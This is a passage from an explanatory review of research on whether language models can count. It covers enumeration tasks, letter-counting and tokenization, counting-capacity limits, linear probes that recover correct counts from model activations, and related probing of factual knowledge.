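In *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*, Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) adapted the children's tasks for five models. In the naming task, a model received, for example, the word "table" repeated many times and had to say how many times it appeared. In the production task, it had to write a letter or word a given number of times. The target numbers ran from 10 to 100 in steps of ten. Every word was a single token, so the way text is split into tokens could explain errors only on letters.

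In separate conditions, the researchers told the models to count with visible marks, to count only "in your mind", or not to count at all, or did not mention counting. When told to count visibly, all five models numbered or grouped their items in the production task. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made no errors in their valid responses, Llama 70B made one and GPT-4.1 made three. Qwen 32B made 57, mostly by miscopying a list that it had already counted correctly.

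Naming was much less accurate than production, even with the same instruction. In one response, GPT-4.1 listed "storm" in six labelled lines of ten, then wrote that there were seven lines and answered 70. Children show the opposite pattern, since many can answer "how many?" before they can give the right number of objects. The token limit may explain part of the models' difficulty, because naming allowed half as many tokens as production (256 against 512 for letters), which left little room to number a long list.

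Hou and colleagues suspect that visible counting is superficial. A model that has just written "36" can predict "37" from that alone, without keeping an internal tally. But people also count aloud by saying the word that follows the last one, and a child who does this and stops at the requested number passes Give-N. The stronger criticism is that the models hardly ever counted unless told to, with only one uninstructed production response, from Gemini, using systematic counting. Subset-knowers also rarely count when asked for a number of things.

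But when the better models didn't count, their answers were close to the target, unlike a child's random handful. GPT-4.1 was off by an average of 3% of the target when the instructions did not mention counting, and by 8% when they forbade it. Llama 70B was off by 69% and 132%, respectively. Every model made larger errors on larger targets. Without counting, GPT-4.1 therefore looks more like an adult who estimates than like a two-knower.

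The researchers also examined Llama 70B's last-layer activations while it wrote "apple" repeatedly. When it had been told to count mentally, the main patterns in these activations changed steadily as the list grew, as a running tally would. When it counted visibly, the leading pattern instead dipped at multiples of ten. The steady change only suggests a tally, because it might instead reflect the length of the text.

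### Training networks on words and quantities separately

It is hard to tell which counts were in a finished language model's training data. Chang and Bisk (2025) avoided this problem in *Language Models Need Inductive Biases to Count Inductively* by training small networks from scratch. They define counting as matching a number word, written '3', to a cardinality, written |3|. A network counts inductively if it learns to match words to cardinalities up to some limit and can then continue past that limit.

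The networks had to output a running count as they read a row of identical symbols. In the main comparisons, they saw rows of up to 50 items in training and had to count to 100 in the test. The researchers used several methods to teach them the words for 51 to 100 without showing them that many items. The transformers, which have the same basic design as large language models, came in five versions that encoded position differently. The table gives the best of five training runs and, for the transformers, the range across the five versions.

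| How training supplied the larger number words | Four-layer transformers, accuracy on unseen counts | One-layer LSTM, accuracy on unseen counts |
|---|---|---|
| Reciting the words in order | 0% | not reported |
| Counting a different symbol up to 100 | 69% to 100% | 100% |
| Starting short counts from a higher number | 46% to 99% | 100% |

The first row is the closest parallel to a child who recites to ten. The transformers learned to recite the whole list perfectly, including '51' after '50'. Three of the five versions also counted rows of the trained length perfectly, but none correctly counted longer rows, such as a row of 51.

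Having counted a different symbol up to 100 made the task much easier, like a child who has counted 100 bananas and now has to count 100 apples. The last condition was a stricter test of induction. A row might begin with '30', making its first item '31', so the network could practise the words for larger numbers even though no row had more than 50 items. Only one version of the four-layer transformer came close to perfect, and it failed when test rows were four times as long as those in training.

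The LSTM, an older kind of network that reads one item at a time and updates a stored state, generalised perfectly in both conditions where Chang and Bisk report results for it. It can apply the same "add one" step to each new item, however many there are, whereas a transformer has only as many successive steps as it has layers. Correct counts within the trained range therefore do not show that a transformer has learned the successor function. But these networks were tiny and trained only on these tasks, so their failures do not show that a large model trained on varied text must fail the same way.

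### How much a failed task shows

In the puppet experiment, subset-knowers were wrong on about 48% of trials and children who understood counting on 12%, so an error was about four times as likely from a subset-knower. If a child was equally likely to be in either group beforehand, one error raises the probability that the child is a subset-knower to about 80%. That is useful evidence but far from decisive, and we can estimate its strength only because another test had already separated the two groups. A Pirahã adult's failure to say "eight" is no evidence about whether she can track eight things, since she would fail either way.

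A two-knower's failures on different tasks are stronger evidence when taken together, because they are closer to independent. She cannot give three objects, correct a set after counting it, or tell whether a puppet has counted out six. No single difficulty with speech, memory or handling objects explains all three failures. By contrast, if Pirahã adults can match eight spools but cannot remember or name the number, their failures suggest missing words or limited memory rather than a failure to grasp exact equality.

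A comparable test of a language model would include naming, production and matching tasks. In the matching task, the model would be given a row of plums and would write "plate" once for each plum, without stating a total. If a model failed all three tasks, with single-token words and room to write, there would be much better reason to doubt that it grasps quantity than if it only gave the wrong total. Hou and colleagues did not include a matching task, but several of their models could produce up to 100 items almost without error and still misstate the length of a list. This suggests a difficulty with naming totals more than a general inability to count.

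## What the pattern of errors shows by itself

Someone who sees only a model's answers can still measure how far off the wrong ones are and find out which changes to the question make them more or less common. Different explanations of an error predict different patterns, so she can rule out some explanations without looking inside the model.

### The letters in "strawberry"

The most popular explanation of letter-counting errors is tokenization. OpenAI's GPT-4o receives "strawberry" as three tokens, "st", "raw" and "berry" (Fu, Ferrando and colleagues, 2024, *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*). Nothing in that input shows that "berry" contains two r's, so the model can only have learned this in training, for example from text that spells the word out.

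If that is the problem, models should do much better when each letter is its own token. Xu and Ma (2024) tested this in *LLM The Genius Paradox*. They asked nine models how often a given letter occurs in each of 500 words. GPT-4o was right 82.4% of the time, and the others between 27.2% and 60.8%. When Xu and Ma forced the tokenizer to split each word into single letters, accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

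One objection is that models rarely see words split into separate characters during training, so splitting them may add one difficulty while it removes another. Xu and Ma partly answer this by splitting film reviews the same way and finding that models could still tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones almost as well as before. But a model can misread many letters in a review and still judge it correctly, whereas one misread letter can make a count wrong.

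The tokenization explanation also predicts that two r's should be harder to count in one token than in separate tokens, since only the first case requires knowing that a token contains the letter twice. Fu and colleagues had eight models count every letter in 10,000 words. GPT-4o made a mistake on 17% of the words, and most of the models made mistakes on more than half. For letters that occur exactly twice, error rates were similar whether or not both were in the same token. Errors correlated more strongly with the number of repeated letters in a word (0.45 to 0.72) than with the number of tokens (0.14 to 0.30). The models rarely reported letters that were absent, so Fu and colleagues concluded that the models can recognise letters but not count them.

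A simpler explanation fits much of this evidence. Most letters in a word appear only once, so a model that knows which letters are present and answers "1" for each will be right about most letters and wrong about the repeated ones. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) found this behaviour in Gemma and Qwen models, which overwhelmingly answered "1". Llama models instead spread their answers almost evenly over the possible counts, and their accuracy was close to chance. We would expect neither pattern from a model that counts letters and occasionally makes a mistake.

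A larger study, *CharBench* (Uzan and Pinter, 2025), suggests that tokenization matters more for some questions about letters than for others. It tested seven models on strings of four to ten letters. On average, they were right 77% of the time when asked how many times a letter occurs, but only 44% when asked for the position of its first occurrence. Counting accuracy had almost no correlation with the number of tokens (−0.05) and correlated more strongly with the true count (−0.31) and the length of the word (−0.21). But models were worse at locating a letter when it was in a long token. This may be because they learn which letters a token such as "berry" contains more reliably than they learn the order of those letters.

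These correlations only compare tokenized words, so we can't use them to predict how a model trained on single letters from the start would do. They also leave some effects unexplained. *Counting Ability of Large Language Models and Impact of Tokenization* (2024) found that accuracy depended on how common a letter is in ordinary writing, even in random strings where each letter was equally likely to appear. Fu and colleagues had attributed a similar effect to common letters repeating more often within words, but that can't explain the effect in random strings.

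The best evidence that tokenization is not the whole explanation is that GPT-4o's accuracy approached 100% when Xu and Ma let it write out its reasoning. It received the same tokens as before, so it must have been able to recover the spelling. The ChatGPT voice mode that Husk tested, by contrast, spelled out "seventeen" correctly and still miscounted the e's. Tokenization makes it harder to answer directly, but it is a poor explanation for an error that remains after the model has spelled out the word.

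### Rows of identical items

Dai and Fan used a test that needs no knowledge of spelling in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models* (2026). They gave models rows such as "a, a, a, a" and asked how many times "a" occurs. They began with one item, usually added one item at a time, and accepted only the exact number. A model's counting capacity is the length up to which it gives the exact count more often than not.

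Models sometimes slip on a short row and then get longer ones right, so Dai and Fan could not simply stop at the first error. Instead they looked for the best place to cut the record of right and wrong answers in two. Suppose a model answers n questions, of which c₁ of the first k are right and c₂ of the rest. The log-likelihood of a cut after the kth question is:

ℓ(k) = c₁ ln p₁ + (k − c₁) ln(1 − p₁) + c₂ ln p₂ + (n − k − c₂) ln(1 − p₂)

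Here p₁ = c₁/k is the accuracy before the cut and p₂ = c₂/(n − k) is the accuracy after it. The capacity is the cut with the highest ℓ(k) among those where p₁ is above one half and p₂ is below it. The cut counts only if its log-likelihood is more than ln n higher than that of a single accuracy for the whole record.

Suppose a model is asked about rows of 1 to 20 items. It gets the first twelve right except for 7, and the last eight wrong except for 15. Fitting one accuracy to rows of up to 12 items and another to longer rows gives a log-likelihood of about −6.5, compared with −13.5 for a single accuracy of 60%. The difference of 7 exceeds ln 20, which is about 3, so the model's capacity is 12.

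A model with only a rough sense of length is unlikely to reach a high capacity by luck. If it narrowed each answer to four numbers and picked one at random, it would have a less than one in a thousand chance of getting most of the first 49 lengths right.

Dai and Fan measured 205 models, many of them both with and without reasoning (text that a model writes to work through a problem before it answers). The median capacity was 50 items. The highest was 627, for Claude Opus 4 with reasoning, although the test allowed for rows of up to 3,000. The median rose only from 35 for models released in 2023 (only four models) to 56 for those released in 2026, while the amount of text that models accept grew about eighty-fold. Newer models from the same company can also be worse. Without reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 had a capacity of 618, compared with 179 for Claude Opus 5.

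Accuracy usually stays close to 100% as length increases, then collapses. It typically falls from above 80% to below 20% over a range of lengths about a tenth of the capacity. Claude Fable 5 gave the exact count at nearly every length up to 317 and failed soon after. The length at which a model fails is fairly stable, though a single run can differ from others of the same model by 20% to 30%.

When the Pirahã adults in Gordon's experiments estimated quantities, their errors grew in proportion to the number of objects. Someone estimating this way would already be wrong about most rows of 40. A model that is almost always exact up to 45 items and almost always wrong beyond 55 must therefore be using a more precise method than estimation, at least up to the point where it starts to fail.

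### Errors of exactly one hundred

Many of the wrong answers are off by between one and five, but on longer rows others cluster at about 100 too high, 100 too low or 50 too low. In one test, Gemini 3.7 Flash gave 47 wrong answers on rows beyond its capacity, and 32 of them were exactly 100 too low.

To check whether this was a mistake in writing three-digit numbers, Dai and Fan asked for the answer in English words. Of the 62 wrong answers, 31 had the same error, such as "one hundred ninety-seven" for 297. When they asked only for the last digit of the count, on rows of up to 479 items, Gemini was right 233 times out of 240. Guessing would be right about 24 times. So the model still has exact information about the row when its total is wrong by a hundred. That would be very surprising if it were just producing a plausible large number. But it reasons before it answers, so it may have lost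 the hundred in its written working.

Other errors look more like guesses. When answers are off by more than ten, they tend to be round numbers, and a model may give the same round number for many different lengths. If a model answers 200 when there are 300 items, it could have counted but missed 100, or it could have lost count and given a round number. Telling these apart takes a long series of answers rather than a single error, because the answers keep rising with the true count in the first case but not in the second.

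Capacity also depends on what is in the row. Here are the capacities of four models with different items and separators:

| Model | "a" with commas | "α" with commas | "汉" with commas | "a" with spaces | "a" with § signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 351 | 289 | 214 | 217 | 349 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 370 | 96 | 53 | 141 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89 | 84 | 69 | 42 | 19 |
| GPT-4.1 | 55 | 101 | 84 | 39 | 41 |

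A procedure that responded only to the items would not depend on the separator, yet replacing commas with section signs reduced Claude Sonnet 4.6's capacity by almost nine tenths. The number of tokens explains very little of the drop. Still, across 16 models and 11 such formats, differences between models accounted for about 77% of the variation in capacity (on a logarithmic scale), and differences between formats accounted for 6%. The models also ranked in much the same order from one format to another. This suggests each model has some general ability to count, which the format can help or hinder. The evidence is weaker for six open-weight models with similar capacities, where the format mattered nearly as much as the model.

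### Why writing things down may not help

Dai and Fan compared 77 models with reasoning on and off. The median change in counting capacity was zero, even though the median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on. Sixteen models ran out of tokens before they reached a clear limit on counting, but quadrupling the token allowance raised the median gain only from zero to one item. But some models changed a lot with reasoning on. Capacity rose by more than half in seven models and fell by more than a third in two.

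This seems to conflict with Xu and Ma's finding that reasoning almost eliminated GPT-4o's errors on letters. Dai and Fan's explanation is that a written note helps only if the model can tell which item it refers to. After writing "t, r: one r so far", the model can find its place in "strawberry" again by looking for the "a" that comes next. In a row of identical a's, the note "37 so far" doesn't help it find the 38th, because they all look the same. To use the note, the model must already know how far along the row it is, which is what the note was meant to record. A person can cross items off with a pencil, but the model cannot mark its input.

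Further tests support this explanation. Claude Sonnet 5, with a counting capacity of 89, could follow a chain of about 300 links in which each word pointed to another, and could keep a running total through 320 written additions and subtractions. In both tasks, each step had its own text that the model could refer back to. But when Dai and Fan asked two models to copy a row of identical items, both copied more than 400 items exactly, then dropped or repeated whole stretches. Copying requires no total, so at least part of the difficulty is keeping track of position.

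The written reasoning shows what happens when a model loses its place while counting. Dai and Fan examined 697 reasoning texts that led to wrong answers. In 125 of them, the model listed items until it reached a round number, and in 96 it continued past the end of the row in the question. In both cases it was counting its own list instead of the one in the question. This may also be why the models that Hou and colleagues tested were better at producing a given number of items than at saying how long a list was, since a model that numbers its own items doesn't need to match them to a given list.

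A model's written reasoning is not a reliable record of how it got its answer, even when the answer is right. One model stopped its tally at 93, wrote "I'll settle on 198 as my count", and was correct. In 434 of the 697 wrong cases, the model's answer did not follow from its visible working. Written reasoning is therefore weak evidence that the model used the method it describes, even when the explanation is good, and flaws in the explanation are weak evidence that the model has no way of counting.

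### When accuracy depends on what is being counted

Gelman and Gallistel's abstraction principle holds that one can count any collection, whatever it contains. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (Ríos-García, Alampara and Jablonka, 2026) tests whether language models behave as if this were true. In its test, WhatCounts, a model has to count the items in a list of addresses, chemicals, cities, people's names, phone numbers or symbols. The items are separated by vertical bars, and the lists contain no duplicates and nothing that shouldn't be counted.

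The paper compares each model's accuracy on its best and worst categories. It reports variation of over 40%, but only OpenAI's o3 had a gap that large, at about 41 percentage points. The gaps were about 24 points for Claude Sonnet 4, 14 for DeepSeek-V3 and 6 for Kimi K2. The smaller gaps could be due to chance, but o3's is much too large for that. With 80 lists per category, a model that was equally good at all six categories and right half the time would typically show a gap of about 14 points.

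Several obvious explanations do not explain the gap. Chemical names take about 41 tokens each and symbols about three, but when the researchers chose lists with similar numbers of tokens, every model still had a gap of more than 25 points. Telling the models what the separator was made little difference. Putting a tag around each item nearly eliminated the gap for DeepSeek but did not reduce it for o3. More reasoning tended to widen o3's gap.

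Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that language models approximate algorithms instead of implementing them, and that the approximation depends on the meaning of the input. Their results support the first claim better than the second. Scrambling the tokens within each item changed accuracy substantially, but when the researchers also named the separator, the results were similar to those for normal lists. They take this to suggest that the models respond more to the usual distribution of tokens in a category than to the category's meaning.

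The errors could also come from trouble dividing the list into items. Counting requires this step as well as keeping a tally, and a tally that works the same way for everything will still give the wrong total if the first step misses a chemical. The tests with tags were meant to rule this out. When asked to add the tags themselves, the other models did better than they did at counting, but o3 did not. Trouble dividing up the list therefore remains a plausible explanation for o3, the one model with a gap of over 40 points, although it is odd that ready-made tags did not help.

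By Evans's standard of generality, a model with one method for counting cities and an unrelated one for chemicals would lack something important to a concept of number, because it could judge that there are twelve cities without being able to make the same judgement about chemicals. Training can produce skills that are nearly this narrow. Xu and Ma trained a Llama 3 model to count how often a letter occurs, and its accuracy at this rose from 34.6% to 70.4%. But its accuracy at counting the different letters in a word fell from 57.8% to 35.0%, and it also got worse at stating how long words are. If the training had improved a general ability to count, the model should have improved at these related tasks too.

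WhatCounts doesn't establish anything so extreme for o3. A person would also make more mistakes counting a page of chemical names than a page of cities, and nobody would infer that she had two concepts of twelve. The important question is whether o3 uses one tally for all the categories, as Budding's account of tacit knowledge would require. Unequal accuracy could come from a single tally that receives better input for some categories, or from several separate tallies. Telling these apart would require intervening on the tally itself.

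### Asking a question and measuring a probability

All these tests score the number a model gives in reply to a question, which may understate what the model has learned, as it did in Hu and Frank's grammar tests. In *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, Hu and Levy (2023) had already compared the same two methods on six models from the GPT-3 and Flan-T5 families. One method is to give a model words such as "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is". The other is to quote the same words and ask the model which word is most likely to come next.

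Hu and Levy tested language models on word prediction, the plausibility of events, and grammar. Measuring the probabilities a model assigned to text nearly always gave results as good as or better than asking it questions. They concluded that a model's failure to answer such questions is not conclusive evidence that it lacks the knowledge, and suggested that its probabilities could be treated as a measure of its competence and its replies as a measure of its performance.

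*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) complicates that suggestion. It repeated the comparison for grammar with 21 newer models. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters still did better when the researchers measured probabilities, but larger ones did better when asked. Both methods gave high accuracy but agreed only weakly with each other (a kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). So measuring probabilities is not simply a more accurate way to test the same knowledge. A model may answer questions about grammar using something other than what guides its choice of verbs.

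A wrong total should be compared with the model's other outputs. If a model answers "5" to a question about four plums, it matters whether "4" was a close second or had almost no probability, but a test that scores only the reply can't distinguish these cases. Researchers could also check whether, after a story that mentions four plums one by one, the model gives a higher probability to "the four plums" than to "the five plums". If it does, that would show that its predictions are sensitive to the number even when it can't report it. If it doesn't, that would be stronger evidence that it lacks the concept than a wrong reply to a direct question, though a larger model might fail this test and still answer the question correctly.

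### Miscounting and mathematics

In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. They wrote their proofs in ordinary language and had the same time as the contestants, two sessions of four and a half hours. It seems strange that systems of this general kind can write such proofs while many of them miscount a row of a's.

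Being good at mathematics does not seem to make a model good at counting. In an earlier study by Xu and Ma, a Llama 3 model solved 78.9% of a set of school mathematics problems but counted letters correctly only 34.6% of the time. Models with extra training in mathematics or theorem proving were no better at these counting tasks than general models. Programming models could write code that counted perfectly but often failed when asked for the answer in words. Among Dai and Fan's models, capacity correlated only weakly (0.24) with scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

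The comparison isn't entirely fair, because a model can return to the distinct lines of a proof and check them, whereas the counting tests forbade tools and used rows with no distinct parts to return to. But it shows that "it can't count these" and "it has no concept of number" are very different claims. A model may have no concept of number, no exact procedure for counting, or a procedure that works only within limits.

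Behaviour distinguishes the last two well. A model with no exact procedure would have to estimate or guess, and neither would produce dozens of exact answers followed by a sudden collapse in accuracy, or totals wrong by exactly a hundred. Dai and Fan's results are therefore strong evidence that many models have an exact procedure with a limited range. The Gemma and Qwen models that nearly always answer "1" appear to have no procedure for counting letters, at least when they answer directly. A model can be in one group for letters and the other for rows.

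It is less clear that the exact procedure is counting. In a row of identical items, the total depends only on the length of the text, so a model might have learned to convert length into a number. Dai and Fan also gave six open-weight models rows in which the target item was mixed with others. The models' accuracy fell to between 10% and 48%, at counts they had handled easily in uniform rows. This would happen if the models had been relying on length, but also if they could count and had trouble ignoring the other items.

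Wrong totals are weak evidence about whether a model has a concept of number. Suppose a model can count up to 50 items accurately and someone gives it a row of 200. It will almost certainly be wrong whether it lacks the concept or has the concept but a limited counting procedure. The likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the error should barely change anyone's mind. Exact totals for short rows don't settle the question either, because a turnstile can count accurately without a concept of number. The question depends on whether the model can use numbers in other ways, so a correct proof about whole numbers is stronger evidence for the concept than a miscounted row is against it.

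Behaviour also doesn't show whether a model that answers 70 for a row of 80 never arrived at 80, or arrived at it and lost it before the output. Dai and Fan therefore went on to examine the activations of six models.

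## Reading the correct count from a model that answers wrongly

When a model answers 70 for a row of 80 items, researchers usually train a linear probe on its activations to find out whether they ever encoded the correct count. The probe is separate from the model and reads the activations without changing them.

### How a linear probe works

Researchers start with lists whose lengths they know. They run the model on each list and record the residual-stream vector at one layer and one position, usually the last position before the answer. For list i, call this vector xᵢ and the true count yᵢ. The probe predicts w · xᵢ + b, where w contains one weight for each number in the vector and b is a constant. Training finds the w and b that minimise

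Σ (yᵢ − w · xᵢ − b)² + α‖w‖²

The sum measures how far the predictions are from the true counts. The last term adds up the squared weights and multiplies the total by a constant α that the researchers choose, so it penalises large weights. Statisticians call this ridge regression. A large model's vector contains thousands of numbers, while the researchers may have only a few hundred lists. Without the penalty, many sets of weights would fit the training lists perfectly, and some would fit only because of coincidences in those lists.

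If the researchers first subtract the averages from the activations and the counts, the best weights are

w = (XᵀX + αI)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X has one row per list, y is the column of counts, and I is the identity matrix. The constant b then adds the averages back.

Suppose a model has vectors of only two numbers. Lists of 3, 4 and 5 items produce (1, 7), (3, 4) and (5, 7). Subtracting the averages leaves (−2, 1), (0, −2) and (2, 1) for the activations and −1, 0 and 1 for the counts. With α = 1, the formula gives the first activation a weight of 4/(8 + 1), or about 0.44. The second gets a weight of 0/(6 + 1), which is 0, because it does not rise or fall with the count. The probe's prediction is 4 + 0.44 × (first activation − 3).

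Now the model reads a new list of five items, its vector is (4.6, 5), and it answers "6". The probe predicts 4 + 0.44 × 1.6, which is about 4.7 and rounds to the correct count, 5.

Researchers can test a probe fairly only on lists it was not trained on. In five-fold cross-validation, they divide the lists into five groups, train a probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until they have tested on every group.

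### Seven models and the same lists

In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven open-weight models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The items were common English words, rare English words, words from one other language, words in a mixture of scripts, or random strings of letters and digits. The models had to return only the number of items.

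On lists of ten to fifteen common words, Qwen 32B was much more accurate when the number of items was even. It was right about all 20 lists of ten items but only one of the 20 lists of eleven. It got 75% of the lists of twelve right, 25% of the lists of thirteen, 85% of the lists of fourteen and none of the lists of fifteen. It usually answered "12" for eleven items and often "14" for fifteen, replacing an odd number with a nearby even one.

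A missing concept of number would not explain why a model is right about lists of ten items, wrong about eleven and mostly right about twelve. But its right answers about twelve may be misleading, because a model that tends to answer "12" will usually be right about lists of twelve whether or not it has counted them. We therefore cannot tell from its answers alone whether it distinguishes eleven items from twelve.

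Other models tended to give different wrong answers. Llama 70B nearly always answered too low, and OLMo 32B repeatedly gave a few mid-sized numbers such as 8, 9 and 11. A classifier given 40 wrong answers from one of the seven models identified the model 93% of the time. Even models from the same family made different errors. Gemma 27B tended to give even numbers, while the smaller Gemma 9B gave one fixed number for most longer lists. All seven models were also more accurate on random strings than on common words, although the strings had about four times as many tokens per item. This is hard to explain if every model miscounts because tokenization breaks up the items.

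The researchers then trained ridge probes on 520 lists of common words, 40 of each length, using each model's final-layer activations at the position where it answers. The table compares the models with their probes. The last two columns cover only the lists that each model got wrong.

| Model | Typical wrong answer | Model's accuracy | Probe for the true count, on wrongly answered lists | Probe for the model's own answer, on the same lists |
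|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 14B | nearby even number | 58% | 89% | 55% |
| Qwen 32B | nearby even number | 70% | 85% | 45% |
| Qwen 72B | too high | 89% | 86% | 44% |
| R1-Distill (Qwen 32B trained to reason) | even number, usually too low | 40% | 93% | 40% |
| Gemma 27B | too low, often even | 39% | 90% | 67% |
| OLMo 32B | one of a few mid-sized numbers | 30% | 95% | 73% |
| Llama 70B | too low | 47% | 96% | 76% |

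Qwen 32B answered correctly on 5% of lists of eleven items, while a probe on its activations was right on 85%. On lists of fifteen, the figures were 0% and 93%. The activations therefore distinguished eleven items from twelve, even though the model's answers mostly did not.

### Which comparison supports the claim

The probe was right and the model wrong on 346 of the 520 lists for OLMo (66.5%) but on only 51 for Qwen 72B, mainly because OLMo is wrong so often. Ait Hou and colleagues warn against treating this difference as evidence of far more hidden knowledge in OLMo. OLMo's probe was right on 96.2% of the lists, and OLMo itself was wrong on 69.8%. If these were independent, they would coincide on 0.962 × 0.698 = 0.67 of the lists, almost exactly the observed share. The same calculation comes within two percentage points of the observed share for every model.

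The probe's accuracy on the wrongly answered lists alone is better evidence. It ranges from 85% to 96%. Probes trained on shuffled counts, with each list given another list's count, were right about 7% of the time. Always guessing the most common true length among a model's failures would have been right 11% to 26% of the time. The match with independence is consistent with this evidence, because it means the count is nearly as easy to read when the model is wrong as when it is right. The probe's accuracy does differ somewhat for Qwen 32B (85% when the model is wrong, 95% when it is right), perhaps because most of the model's errors were on longer lists, where the probe was also less accurate.

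Probes of the same kind recovered the model's own answer in only 40% to 76% of the wrong cases. This is evidence against the possibility that the final activations contain only the number the model is about to give, and that a probe recovers the true count by learning, for example, that it is often eleven when the model is about to answer "12". The contrast between recovering the true count and recovering the model's answer is weaker for OLMo and Llama, whose wrong answers are concentrated on fewer numbers. It may be exaggerated for Qwen, which writes "12" one digit at a time. At the position where the answer begins, Qwen only has to choose the "1", so the rest of its answer may not be settled yet.

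These comparisons don't rule out that the probe detects the length of the text instead of the count. As one check, the study applied Qwen 32B's probe, without retraining, to the other kinds of list, where the number of tokens per item differs.

### The limits of the readable count

If activations represented counts as equal steps along one direction, a probe trained on short lists should also work on longer ones. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a probe on Qwen 32B's activations for lists of 3 to 10 items and tested it on lists of 11 to 15. The probe predicted about 9.9 for every longer length and was never right, at any of the four layers they show.

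But when they trained the probe on every length except one, such as 12, it was right about the missing length more than 70% of the time. So the activations do put lengths in order, with 12 between 11 and 13, but the direction that tracks length up to 10 does not track it beyond 10. This is weaker than an open-ended representation of number, but it is enough to tell apart the lengths on which Qwen fails.

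Qwen and Gemma kept favouring even numbers when the researchers reworded the question or asked for the number of arguments the model would pass to a software tool. But when told to write out the items with numbers before answering, Qwen 32B and Gemma 27B were right on 98% to 100% of lists of 10 to 15 items. OLMo, which was wrong about nearly all such lists when answering directly, reached 100% on even lengths and 97% on odd ones. Numbering the items works better here than on rows of identical a's, perhaps because each item differs from its neighbours and the model can keep its place.

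These results make it likely that the models have a procedure for counting fifteen things. They don't show that direct answers are wrong because the model fails to use a correct count it already has, since enumeration may be a different procedure that produces a count from the text the model writes.

If the correct count is present near the end of the network, a small change to the last layers might make the model output it. Other measurements on Qwen suggested that a late MLP block pushed the answer away from the correct digit, so the researchers multiplied one late block's output by −0.5. The layer then passed on x + a − m/2 instead of x + a + m, where x is the layer's input, a is its attention output and m is its MLP output. They chose the best layer using half of a model's failures on odd lengths and tested the change on the other half, repeating this with 20 random splits.

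On average, the change corrected 20% of the failures of Qwen 32B and 25% of those of Qwen 14B, but only 5.5% of those of Gemma 27B. A preliminary test on eight failures had given much higher rates, six out of eight for Qwen 32B and about 69% for Gemma, because the researchers had chosen the best layer and measured its success on the same few examples. Even for Qwen, the change spoiled more answers than it corrected when applied to lists in general (182 against 84).

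Gemma and Qwen therefore make similar errors and have similarly readable counts, but respond differently to the same change. A shared error is weak evidence of a shared cause, whether the proposed cause is a faulty late layer or a missing concept.

### Counting repetitions in video

In *RepProbe*, Khoshnoodi and Bargal (2026) found a similar gap in models that answer questions about videos. They cut exercise videos into clips with 1 to 20 repetitions of a movement, and generated simple animations, such as a disc flashing 1 to 20 times. They compared the answers of two models, Cosmos-Reason2 and Qwen3-VL, with those of linear probes trained on 1,000 clips.

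The probe can be compared directly with the output head because both are linear and both use the final-layer vector from which the model starts its answer (the model only rescales the vector before the output head). If the probe can recover the count, some linear output head could have done so too. The table shows how often the probe and the model's own output head each came within one of the true count.

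| Clips | Cosmos-Reason2: answer | Cosmos-Reason2: probe | Qwen3-VL: answer | Qwen3-VL: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exercise, all counts | 38% | 50% | 24% | 45% |
| Exercise, 14 to 20 repetitions | 19% | 46% | 5% | 39% |
| Animations, 1 to 6 repetitions | 54% | 92% | 58% | 94% |
| Animations, 14 to 20 repetitions | 0% | 91% | 0% | 94% |

On the exercise clips, Qwen3-VL's answers were off by an average of 7.9 repetitions, which is worse than guessing at random between 1 and 20 (about 6.7). The probe was off by an average of 3.1. Qwen3-VL's answers clustered on a few numbers, and about 14% of them were 10. When the researchers compared only the scores for the words "one" to "twenty", Qwen3-VL's most common choice was "fifteen" and Cosmos-Reason2's was "eighteen", whatever the true count.

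Longer exercise clips tend to contain more repetitions, so a probe could predict the count fairly well by estimating duration. Khoshnoodi and Bargal tested this for Cosmos-Reason2. Predicting the count from duration alone gave an average error of 57% of the true count, compared with 30% for the probe. After controlling for duration, the probe's predictions still had a correlation of 0.71 with the true count, compared with 0.33 for the model's answers.

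All the animations last four seconds, so duration gives no clue to the count, but the most dramatic figures in the table are still hard to interpret because both models received only about 16 frames of each animation. Showing a disc appear and disappear 20 times takes at least 40 frames, so no system could have seen 20 separate flashes. The probe's success on 14 to 20 flashes must come from some pattern in the sampled frames that varies with the count, and the models could not be expected to report flashes that were missing from their input. Animations with 1 to 6 repetitions are a fairer test because 16 frames are enough to show every repetition. On these, the probe was within one of the true count more than 90% of the time, while the models' answers were that close just over half the time.

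### Facts that a model can recognise but does not state

Before these counting studies, researchers had found evidence that models encode correct answers to factual questions that they get wrong. Those probes use the model's activations for a proposed answer to predict whether that answer is correct. They don't predict the answer itself, as counting probes do, because possible facts can't all be placed on a simple scale.

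In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) drew 30 answers to each question from Mistral and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and used a probe to choose one. Asked which town in southeast Wales became a World Heritage Site in 2000, one Mistral model answered Caerleon 29 times and Blaenavon once. The probe chose Blaenavon, the correct answer. On trivia questions where this model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once, its ordinary answer was correct 11% of the time, compared with 15% for a random choice from the 30 answers and 53% for the probe's choice.

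The effect also appeared in arithmetic. In one question, Colleen buys 50 pencils and Joy buys 30, at $4 each, and the task is to find how much more Colleen pays. The model answered $16 in 29 samples and the correct $80 in one. On arithmetic questions of this type, the probe raised accuracy from 10% to 82%.

These are the cases most favourable to the probe. Over all the trivia questions, it raised the same model's accuracy from 63% to 71%, and it gave no gain for the version of Mistral without instruction training. When a probe trained on one task was tested on another, it rarely did better than a measure based on the model's output probabilities. This is evidence against the idea that the model has a single internal signal for "true" that it doesn't use when answering.

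Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the idea more precise. They measure knowledge of a fact as the proportion of pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher:

K = (number of pairs ranked correctly) / (number of pairs)

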